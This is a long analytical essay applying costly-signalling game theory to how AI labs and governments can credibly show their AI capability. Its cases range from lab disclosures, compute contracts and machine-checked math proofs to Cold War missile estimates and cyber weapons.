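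The objection is stronger if precise claims are risky even when they are true. A lab may have to defend itself against a weak lawsuit, or a court may make a mistake. Kartik notes that such a fixed cost changes the model. Suppose Alpha can't lie outright, and its payoff is Beta's estimate of its progress, minus 0.1 if it makes a precise claim. Labs with progress above 0.2 will still be precise, but those below 0.2 will be vague, and Beta will estimate their progress at 0.1. If the fixed cost is 0.3, every lab below 0.6 will be vague. Liability is therefore most harmful when it also falls on honest labs. SB 53's good-faith exception and the early dismissal of weak lawsuits both help reduce this harm.

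A law can also limit vagueness by requiring disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It can redact trade secrets, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. It submits its assessments of risks from internal use to a state office in confidence, so rivals learn nothing from them about unreleased models.

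Anthropic's listing could be used to test the objection that liability makes labs vaguer. If it does, Anthropic's announcements should contain fewer measurable claims than before the listing, while OpenAI's should change less until it goes public. The comparison would have to leave out scores on released models, because outsiders can check those anyway.

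## Which actions by an AI lab are costly signals of capability

Labs that fear lawsuits choose their words carefully, but rivals can also judge them by their actions. For each action, a rival can ask what the lab gives up, whether a weaker lab would give up more or gain less, and what remains unproved about the lab's capability.

| Action | What the lab pays | Would a weaker lab pay more or gain less? | What stays unproved |
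|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that outsiders can test | Running costs, and rivals can study the model | Yes, because tests would expose a weak model | Whether the lab has a better model in-house |
| Committing to buy computing power | Years of payments | Partly. It would expect to earn less from the computers, but it might default | Whether its current models are good |
| Publishing a method that works | Rivals can use the method | Yes, if rivals can test it. But the best labs may have the most to lose | Whether the lab has better methods |
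| Publishing internal measurements | Rivals learn how fast the lab is improving | Only if someone would expose a false figure | Whether the figures are true and comparable |
| Publishing a machine-checked proof | Computing and staff time | Yes. It would need more attempts or more human help | Human help, total cost and how general the model is |
| Attempting problems that outsiders set | The risk of failing in public | Yes, because it would solve fewer of them | Human help, unless someone watches |

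### Releasing a model

Releasing a model is a costly signal of capability. The lab pays to run the model for the public, and a weak lab would gain much less from doing so because customers and testing firms would soon discover that its model was weak. The released model is also evidence of the lab's capability that outsiders can verify.

Publishing a model's weights is a costly signal because the lab gives up some sales when other companies can run the model themselves. In return, testers know that the model hasn't changed between tests. They can also test the same version that people download, whereas Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was a different version.

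A strong lab can lose more from a release than a weak one, because rivals have more to learn from a strong model. The release is still evidence of capability, because outsiders can test the model. If they could see only that a lab had released something, the release would not be a reliable signal of strength, since weak labs would lose less by releasing a model.

A released model proves only that the lab has reached at least that model's level of capability. Suppose Beta thinks Alpha's progress since its last release could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Alpha then releases a model that Beta measures at 0.4. Beta should estimate Alpha's progress at 0.4 if Alpha always releases its best model at once, but at 0.7 if every value from 0.4 to 1 is still equally likely. Even if Beta measures the model perfectly, it can be badly wrong about Alpha's progress if it misjudges the lag between Alpha's internal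 and public models.

### Commitments to buy computing power

In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. According to Fortune, its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Investors could sue over a false figure, so rivals have good reason to believe this one. It is less clear what the commitments imply about Anthropic's models.

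Suppose a contract for computing power costs 10. A strong lab would earn 14 from it and a weak lab would earn 6. Signing also makes investors think the lab is strong, which is worth another 2 to either lab. The strong lab then gains 6 by signing and the weak lab loses 2, so only the strong lab signs.

Now suppose the weak lab has put in only 1 of its own money and can go bankrupt if it can't pay, leaving its suppliers and lenders to bear the rest of the loss. It risks 1 to gain 2, so it signs too, and the contract no longer distinguishes the labs. A large commitment is therefore more convincing when the lab's owners would lose a lot in a default, or when the supplier would lose a lot and has examined the lab's finances first. Rivals can't tell from the total alone who would bear the loss, or how much of the computing power the lab could cancel or resell.

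Even when a weak lab wouldn't sign a contract for computers, signing it shows only that a lab expects to earn a great deal from them. The lab may expect this because its models are good, or because demand for AI is growing and any competent lab could sell more. A rich lab may also sign a contract that a poorer but more capable lab can't afford, a problem that affects costly signals in general.

Beta has a reason to respond to Alpha's contract even if Beta learns nothing from it about Alpha's current models. Once the data centers open, Alpha will be able to train larger models and serve more customers. An expensive press event would not add this capacity. Beta should therefore treat the contract mainly as news about what Alpha will be able to do in a few years.

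### Publishing a method that works

A lab that publishes a working method lets its rivals use it. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, showed that a leader may still publish, hoping to make its rival quit.

In the model, each firm gets an intermediate research result with a quality *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Alpha gets its result first. Each firm then decides whether to pay a cost *c* to develop its result into a product, which will be worth (1 + *x*)/2 on average. If both firms develop products, competition reduces the value of each to a fraction *α* of what it would otherwise be. If Beta knows that Alpha is going ahead, it should go ahead too only if *α*(1 + *x*)/2 is at least *c*, which means

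*x* ≥ 2*c*/*α* − 1.

With *c* at 0.5 and *α* at 0.8, Beta needs a result of at least 0.25 to go ahead. If it knew Alpha had given up, it would go ahead with any result.

Beta can't see whether Alpha has gone ahead, but Alpha can convince it by publishing. Publishing has a small cost, which Alpha would have no reason to bear if it had given up. But if Alpha's result is better than Beta's, Beta can use what it reads to close a fraction *s* of the gap. When *s* is one half, these numbers give the following equilibrium.

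| Quality of Alpha's result | What Alpha does | Chance that Beta quits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.18 | Gives up and publishes nothing | 19% |
| 0.18 to 0.31 | Goes ahead and publishes | 19% to 25% |
| 0.31 to 1 | Goes ahead in secret | 19% |

If Alpha published a result of 0.5 or better, Beta could use it to reach 0.25 even if it had achieved nothing itself, so Beta would never quit. Alpha does better to keep quiet. Beta then thinks there is about an 80% chance that Alpha is working in secret, which is enough to make Beta quit if its own result is poor.

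A rival that ranked labs by what they publish would therefore get the order wrong. In this example, a lab that publishes is committed to its project and has a moderately good result. Labs with the best results don't publish, so they look the same as labs that have given up. If Beta could close only a tenth of the gap, every Alpha that went ahead with its project would publish.

Gill also finds conditions under which publishing is pointless. If development costs are low, Beta will go ahead regardless, so publishing would only help Beta. If competition is strong and costs are moderate, Beta already assumes that Alpha is going ahead even when Alpha publishes nothing. But when costs are high, there is an equilibrium in which Alpha publishes every result it develops, however much Beta can learn from it, because Beta always quits.

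The largest AI labs are probably closest to the case where development is cheap, because the possible prize is so large compared with the cost of continuing. A paper would persuade few of them to stop, but it might deter a smaller company that is deciding whether to train its own frontier model.

Alpha could try to avoid helping Beta by announcing that a method exists without explaining it. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) studies firms that announce pending patents without explaining the technology. The announcement can deter a rival, which may later have to deal with the patent, but the rival also learns from it that the technology is possible. If the two firms' research is similar enough, the rival becomes more hopeful about its own project and invests in it, so the leader prefers to say nothing.

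Press releases by US firms fit this prediction. Angenendt and Ganglmair found more patent announcements in industries where firms tend to cut back when a rival expands, and where firms' research is less alike, as measured indirectly by the similarity of their products. The leading AI labs train similar models in similar ways, so an announcement that a new method works is more likely to encourage rivals than to deter them.

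In Gill's model, Beta can tell that a published result is real. A rival lab can often check a training method by trying it on a small model. But if the method works only at a very large scale, checking it may cost more than the rival can afford.

### Publishing internal measurements

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive correct tokens, the cube root of the product is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

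A lab can measure perplexity long before it turns a model into a product, so rivals could learn of its progress early from published figures. But a weak lab can publish a low perplexity as easily as a strong one can. Its only risk is that an employee or a later release will expose the lie, so the figure is a claim with a lying cost, like those in Kartik's model. That cost may be substantial for a chief scientist, whose colleagues know the real figures.

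Accurate figures can also mislead. A model's perplexity, for example, depends on the test text, how the lab splits it into tokens, and whether the model saw it during training. A rival needs to know all three before it can compare the figure with its own.

An independent tester could turn the measurement into evidence by giving the model newly written text one token at a time and recording its predictions for each token before revealing it. A lab that had the whole text in advance could report any probabilities it liked.

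Publishing true figures also hurts a lab by helping its rivals. If Alpha shows that a bigger training run still brings large improvements, its rivals learn that bigger runs are worth paying for. Alpha loses more when its results are good, so the labs with the best results may be the least willing to share them, as in Gill's model.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

If a lab publishes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, a rival can run the check on its own machines. A lab without a proof can't produce a file that passes.

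On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Within about a day, Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions to satisfy, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed *c* above zero. Anthropic's algorithm needs 2^*o*(*n*) steps, so the exponent shrinks as a fraction of *n* as the puzzles grow.

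Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the lab says it means. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean statement is correct. Its bound is weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but still low enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

Szeider also calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than try every combination. For the better of its two versions, the puzzle needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions a solution must meet). The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a puzzle. OpenAI's result overturns a central assumption in computer science, but it doesn't give the company a faster way to solve practical problems.

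A published proof should change Beta's view of Alpha's model less if Alpha could easily have got the proof some other way. Suppose Beta thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can find such proofs by itself, and a 60% chance that Alpha will publish one if it can. If the model can't, Alpha might still publish a proof found by its staff. If the chance of that is 5%, a published proof raises the probability that the model is capable to 92%. If the chance is 30%, the probability rises to only 67%.

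Solving a famous problem is better evidence of capability because many mathematicians have already tried, and any of them would have wanted the credit. But an old problem can be easier than its age suggests. After OpenAI's model disproved the Erdős conjecture on unit distances in May 2026, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

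Anthropic could interpret OpenAI's refutation better than most rivals. It knew what its own model had needed to refute the same hypothesis, so it had some idea of what OpenAI's model must be able to do.

### Dates and human help

Anthropic said in a short provenance statement posted with its paper that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". It said its researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A rival can't confirm any of this by checking the proof.

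The date matters because OpenAI's announcement would have helped anyone still looking for the algorithm. A lab that hears a hypothesis is false can stop trying to prove it and put all its effort into refuting it. Anthropic published its own paper very soon after the announcement, so it probably had the algorithm already. But the timing doesn't show whether it found the algorithm on 16 October or a week later.

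A lab can make the date it discovered a proof checkable at almost no cost by publishing a cryptographic hash that day. The hash is a short code calculated from the file that contains the proof. When the lab later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file existed on that day. Until then, rivals can learn nothing about the result from the hash.

The claim of "no human input" can't be verified in the same way. The phrase presumably refers to the search for the algorithm, since somebody at Anthropic probably chose the problem and started the model. Anthropic could publish a log of the run, but a dishonest lab could edit a log. An evaluator could watch the model work, but would have to be there before it found the answer.

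A label on the paper's web page makes the claim more believable. It describes the text as primarily AI-generated and human understanding as limited to "some parts". If the label is accurate, Anthropic's researchers could hardly have written the proof themselves. A lab that wanted to look in control of its work would also have preferred to claim full understanding.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of an earlier result, a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who wasn't a mathematician, prompted an unreleased version of Claude to work on the problem. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands. After the first prompts, Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". A lab could invent such details, but that would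 be riskier than making a false three-word claim, because more of its staff would know the details were false.

Help can also come from people outside the lab. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge had been using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. The proof is correct either way, so checking it can't settle how much the two mathematicians' work helped OpenAI's model.

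The Next Web reported that OpenAI first described the result on a press call, before publishing the proof, so reporters had to rely on OpenAI's word. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already posted their work on related problems, with Lean files that anyone could check.

People may also contribute after the model has finished. Experts who examined the May result told Scientific American that it would have been less convincing if people hadn't cleaned up the AI's work. This help doesn't make the model's discovery less real, but a rival estimating how much research a lab has automated should count the hours people spend afterwards.

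### Attempts and cost

The proof checker Lean accepts a correct proof however much it cost to find, so a weak lab could make up for a poor model by running it many more times. When OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, it estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. According to The Next Web, finding the Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for a single agent if all the agents worked throughout.

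The $2,000 also covers only the problems the model solved. A lab that tried a thousand problems and solved ten could quote the same kind of figure and leave out what it spent on the other 990. A rival can't judge the model without knowing how many problems it failed to solve.

OpenAI gave such a number with its next large release. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published mathematical results from an internal frontier model, along with Lean proofs. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted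 hundreds more results on major math problems*.

If each family counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried, or one in 11. Suppose a weaker lab's model can solve only one in 200. To get a single result, the stronger lab needs about 33 hours of computing and the weaker lab needs 600. Either lab could easily use that much computing to get a good headline, so one result does little to show which lab is stronger. But on the same 4,000 problems, the weaker lab would solve only about 20. To match OpenAI's 372 families, it would need more than 74,000 open problems of similar difficulty, and it might not find that many. It could keep retrying the same problems, but those it kept failing would probably be too hard for it.

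A large batch of results is a better signal than one result if the results are of similar quality. Mathematicians can judge the quality by reading the manuscripts, but reading all 722 will take them a long time. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure of 4,000 attempts, but it is more believable than a smaller one would be because it makes the model look worse. A lab that wanted to exaggerate would have claimed to have tried 500 problems and solved most of them. Still, OpenAI might have tried many more than 4,000.

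Rivals don't have to trust the lab's count of the problems it tried if outsiders choose the problems. In February 2026, experts in several fields set ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The experts had already solved all ten, at least two of which had previously been open for years. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Everyone knew there were ten problems, and OpenAI couldn't swap the hard ones for easier ones. But OpenAI ran the model itself, so outsiders couldn't rule out human help. Experts also had to review the attempts, which is slower than checking a proof in Lean.

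### How general the model is

Rivals also want to know whether a model that proves theorems can do other work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI said its May result came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics. The proof alone doesn't confirm this, because a specialized system could have produced the same proof.

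Results in many fields are somewhat better evidence. OpenAI's ten August results ranged from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, so a system built for one kind of problem probably couldn't have found them all, though a system trained only for mathematics might have. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a model can use Lean to check its proofs and keep trying until one passes. No similar tool can check whether a research project is a good choice or whether people will want a product. If Beta fears that Alpha has automated most of its research, a theorem from Alpha should raise Beta's estimate of how likely that is, but by less than the theorem's fame suggests.

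Rivals can test a claim of generality once the lab releases the model. The August results came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI has since released. Rivals can now give Astra new mathematical problems, along with any other work they like. (The original ten problems are no longer a fair test, because the solutions are public.)

In September, OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The proof can't confirm that comparison, because it would be just as valid if OpenAI had found it by running Astra on more computers.

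## Which actions by a state are costly signals of capability

A government can support its claims in all the ways a lab can, and it can also pass laws, deploy weapons and risk its reputation with other governments. Political scientists have studied such signals for decades, mostly to explain how a state convinces others that it is willing to fight. A state can be willing to fight without being able to, so only parts of their models apply to claims about AI capability.

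### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a threat believable. They can sink costs by paying for something, such as a troop mobilization, whether or not a fight follows. Or they can tie their hands with a public commitment, so that voters will punish them if they back down.

Suppose a challenger wants an island that another state holds. The island is worth 10 to a resolved state and 3 to an unresolved one. A state that fights keeps the island but loses 6, so a resolved state would rather fight and an unresolved one would rather give way. One challenger in five attacks no matter how it expects the holder to respond. The others attack only if they expect the holder to give way.

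An unresolved state that passed for a resolved one would keep the island four times in five, which is worth 2.4 on average, so a mobilization that costs 2.4 is enough to stop it from copying a resolved state. In another version, the state can instead vow in public to fight, and it would lose 5 by breaking the vow. Once an unresolved state has made the vow, it would rather fight and lose 3 than back down and lose 5.

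| | Mobilization costing 2.4 | Public vow |
|---|---|---|
| States that send the signal | Resolved only | Both kinds |
| Resolved state's average payoff | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Unresolved state's average payoff | 0 | 1.8 |
| Chance of war if half of states are resolved | 10% | 20% |

The example matches Fearon's two main results. Leaders never bluff in equilibrium, meaning that they never send either signal and then back down. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a real mobilization both sinks costs and ties hands, since the state has to pay for it and is then more likely to win a war. In Slantchev's model, leaders can bluff in equilibrium.

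A public promise can reveal a state's capability if a weak state would expect to fail in public. The promise doesn't make a weak state strong, whereas a vow to fight can make an unresolved state willing to fight. Suppose a government promises that its AI system will pass a difficult outside test by a certain date. A strong system has a 90% chance of passing and a weak one has a 20% chance. If being believed now is worth 3 and failing later is worth −5, a government with a strong system gains 2.5 on average by promising, and one with a weak system loses 1. This works only if outsiders run the test and the leaders who made the promise expect to still be in office when the result comes in.

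Sunk costs are harder to use as signals of capability than of resolve. In a dispute over an island, mobilizing costs a resolved state as much as an unresolved one, but the resolved state is more willing to pay because it values the island more. Two governments that want to look like leaders in AI may value that reputation equally, even if one is less capable. In that case, a huge budget for data centers shows only that a government is rich, unless a less capable country would gain less from the data centers or pay more for them.

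### Costs that continue and costs that a state can recover

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of cost by classifying costs separately by when a state pays them and by whether the amount depends on what it does next. One of the two, installment costs, comes later and doesn't depend on whether the state keeps its word. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear weapons at bases in Europe to show that it will defend its allies, and Quek estimates that one base costs about $260 million a year to maintain.

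A state pays reducible costs immediately but can offset them later by doing what it threatened or promised. Bomb shelters are expensive, but they save lives if the state goes to war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo Bay. This made his threat more believable because a war would endanger fewer American civilians, even though it didn't improve his chances of winning one.

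CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied the four kinds of cost to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | CSET's examples | What it could show about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models, votes in international bodies | That the state expects to pass a test it has promised to take |
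| Sunk | Now | Licensing rules, testing facilities | Mainly wealth |
| Installment | Later | Continuing verification of AI systems, tracking of chips in data centers | That the state can keep paying |
| Reducible | Now, with the chance to recover it | More interpretable AI models | That the state expects its AI to be good enough to recover the cost |

CSET's examples of costly signals are about intentions. A government that builds a testing facility shows that it takes testing seriously, but a country with mediocre models could build the same facility. CSET's report also defines costly signals as ones that leave the sender worse off if it backs down, which describes tied hands better than sunk costs.

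Reducible costs are the most promising of the four for showing capability. Suppose a government spends 10 on an automated laboratory that only advanced AI can run. The laboratory earns 12 for a country that has such AI and 2 for one that doesn't. The capable country gains 2 even if nobody notices, while the other loses 8 and comes out ahead only if it gains more than 8 by fooling its rivals. But the laboratory takes years to build, so a government might start one because it expects to have the AI by the time the building is finished. The spending is therefore better evidence of the government's confidence than of the country's current capability, as is also true of an AI lab's contracts for computing power.

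CSET also warns that states can send costly signals by accident and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. When a government and its companies send the same message, both are more believable.

### What people believe in experiments

In theory, a threat that costs nothing should have little effect when the sender has reason to bluff. Tingley and Walter tested this in a laboratory experiment with money at stake, reported in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011). Some participants defended a market and others decided whether to enter it. The defenders could send free, non-binding threats. These threats kept opponents out in the early rounds, and defenders who had made them became more eager to fight.

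In a related experiment published in 2016, Quek tested one group of participants online and another in a laboratory at MIT. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, and senders could back a threat with a sunk cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, this cost should have separated resolved senders from the rest. Resolved senders paid it more often, so paying was evidence of resolve, but receivers were just as likely to give way when the sender hadn't paid. Threats made without paying deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

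For *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war if Country Z didn't leave a disputed territory. Each person read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

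| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was no more convincing than none, except when the sender could recover it. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a bigger one. Large costs made the threat more believable, although for installment costs the difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 wasn't statistically significant.

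The comparison between kinds of cost is less reliable. All four descriptions in the cost 0 column describe the same free threat, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone changed ratings by up to 1.34 points, more than the highest cost did for any kind except reducible costs. Reducible costs had the largest effect partly because they started from the lowest rating.

Intelligence analysts spend longer assessing a threat than people taking an online survey do, though Quek cites a 2018 study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. All these experiments also asked whether a sender would act, and none tested whether people can infer a sender's capabilities from a costly action.

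### Promises about how a state will use powerful AI

A state that convinces its rivals it has powerful AI may also frighten them into attacking. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use such AI to threaten their survival. Rivals fear that AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest aren't certain that such an advantage is possible, but a rival might start a war because it seems likely enough.

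In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose a war would lower the United States' payoff by 10, and an aggressive United States would gain 50 from exploiting the advantage. If a sunk cost would prevent the war, a restrained United States would accept one of up to 10. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. This means single crossing holds in the wrong direction, so sunk costs can't separate the two types.

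A public promise is little better, because an aggressive United States will make it and then break it if the penalty is less than 50. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer, and the countries that were supposed to impose it may no longer be able to. They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change. A restrained government can lose an election, or its leaders can become more aggressive as they gain power, so even an honest signal may soon be out of date.

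They are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could place many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A rival may also need less reassurance if it isn't sure that the advantage is possible or that the United States will get it.

Type shift, where a state changes after sending a signal, is less of a problem for claims about capability than for claims about intentions. A peaceful government can turn hostile quickly, but a country seldom loses the ability to build something, so a successful demonstration shows a minimum level of capability that rivals can rely on for years.

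Signals of restraint can also reveal capability by accident. Patell and Guest suggest tighter rules for weapons that AI helps to develop, then warn that rivals might take such rules as a sign that the weapons are close. A government with no such weapons could exploit this by announcing rules for them.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one. A resolved state can often send signals that would be costly only for a bluffer, while a peaceful state may have to make itself vulnerable to prove its good intentions. Similarly, a state or a lab can show a strong system more easily than it can prove that it has no stronger one. To prove that, a state might have to let rivals track computing power across the whole country, which could expose secrets it has good reason to keep.

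### The Soviet missile bluff

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Other countries could track the satellite, so they didn't have to rely on Nikita Khrushchev's word that Soviet rockets could reach orbit. But they had no such evidence for his claims about missile numbers. He compared missile production to sausage production, and in November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

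American analysts couldn't count Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union would want. *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows that the estimate of February 1960 relied partly on such calculations and projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In April 1960, a group of intelligence officers concluded that the Soviet Union had only one operational site, at the Tyuratam test range. When analysts wrote the next estimate, they still had no direct evidence of how fast Soviet factories were producing missiles, according to the Office of the Historian. A new estimate in June 1961 had a separate heading for "Pertinent Soviet Statements", alongside evidence from tests and suspected launch sites (CIA, 1961).

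Three months later, analysts cut their figure sharply because of new intelligence, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, and many suspected sites had turned out to have none.

| When analysts made the estimate | Date it refers to | Intercontinental missile launchers |
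|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75 to 125 |
| 1963 | October 1963 | 105 to 120 |

The Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles in 1961, so even the reduced estimate was too high. The forecast for 1963 was much more accurate. The Office of the Historian later estimated that the Soviet force had 105 to 120 launchers in October 1963, within the range analysts had predicted two years earlier.

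Photographs from the U-2 spy plane and Corona satellites did much to resolve the question, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA. The new evidence supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could hit targets in Europe, so the Soviet Union didn't look weak in every respect. Analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their bulky first intercontinental missiles and wait for a better model. Khrushchev later admitted that the first model had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

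Khrushchev's boasts were only one reason Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force. Bird and Bird also list Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and the success of the missile tests. The CIA talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) puts more weight on the real Soviet advances in missiles and space flight than on the mistaken estimates. The tests proved that the Soviet Union could build an intercontinental missile, but Khrushchev's audience too readily believed that it had built hundreds.

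Khrushchev's bluff harmed the Soviet Union. The United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at the same time, though some of this would have happened after Sputnik even if he had said nothing. The new intelligence also exposed him as the Berlin crisis was reaching its height, when appearing strong would have helped him.

A government could try the same bluff with AI by demonstrating one excellent model and then exaggerating how many copies it can run or how widely its armed forces use the model. Satellite images of data centers and power plants make it hard to falsely claim a large amount of computing power, but they don't show what a model can do.

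### A diplomatic reputation for honesty

Khrushchev's exposure also gave other governments a reason to doubt his next claim. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), Anne Sartori argued that diplomacy works because states risk this kind of damage when they bluff. A state that threatens to fight and then backs down loses some of its ability to deter others with words. States therefore tell the truth most of the time, and sometimes concede issues they could have won by bluffing, so that others will believe them when more is at stake.

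Suppose a state could win a minor dispute worth 2 by bluffing, but the other side calls bluffs half the time. If its bluff is called, the state backs down and nobody believes its next threat. There is an 80% chance that a major dispute follows, in which a state without credibility would have to fight and lose 6 instead of settling the dispute through talks. Bluffing therefore brings an average gain of 1 and an average loss of 2.4, so the state concedes the minor dispute.

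The penalty for bluffing is that listeners stop believing the state, just as they stop believing a lab with a record of false claims. This penalty doesn't depend on voters, so it can restrain a dictator as well as an elected leader. Some states still bluff in Sartori's model, but not so often that threats lose all credibility.

Claims about capability are harder to police through reputation than threats are. A challenge tests a threat immediately, but Khrushchev's claims about missile numbers survived for about four years because other countries could not count the missiles. A government with a secret AI program could exaggerate for even longer. A record of keeping promises also proves little about whether a government describes its weapons accurately. To show that, the government would need a record of accurate capability claims that others had been able to check.

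### Showing a cyber weapon without losing it

Proving a capability can also destroy it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, study weapons and sensors that depend on a weakness the rival doesn't know about. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of breaking into a computer may be useless once the enemy fixes the flaw. A state can't deter anyone with a method it keeps secret, and a rival may not believe a claim made without proof.

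Long explained in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that a state should be more willing to reveal a capability if it has others that do the same job and if its rival would take a long time to respond.

| | Rival could respond quickly | Rival would respond slowly |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Hide it. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly had a program called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems, and kept it secret. | Depends on how long the response would take |
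| State has substitutes | Depends on how much the loss would matter | Reveal it. In 1983 the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. |

The same capability can move to a different place in the table over time. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because it had few other ways to get early warning of a war. The Soviet Union learned of it from a spy ring led by John Walker, a member of the US Navy, and began keeping its submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability and talked about it openly, confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines.

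A government that knows of a flaw in a rival's software should usually hide it, because the rival may be able to fix it within days. But the government can reveal that it has an AI model that can find such flaws without saying which ones the model has found. The rival then has to search all its own software, which could take a long time unless it has a similar model.

A government could also prove its claim by telling a rival about a serious flaw in the rival's own software, giving up the chance to exploit it. Suppose a country with a strong model can find a replacement in a week, while a country without one needs a year. If being believed is worth ten weeks of work, only the country with the model will reveal the flaw. Green and Long's advice to reveal capabilities that have substitutes thus fits the single crossing condition, since a capable state loses less by revealing one.

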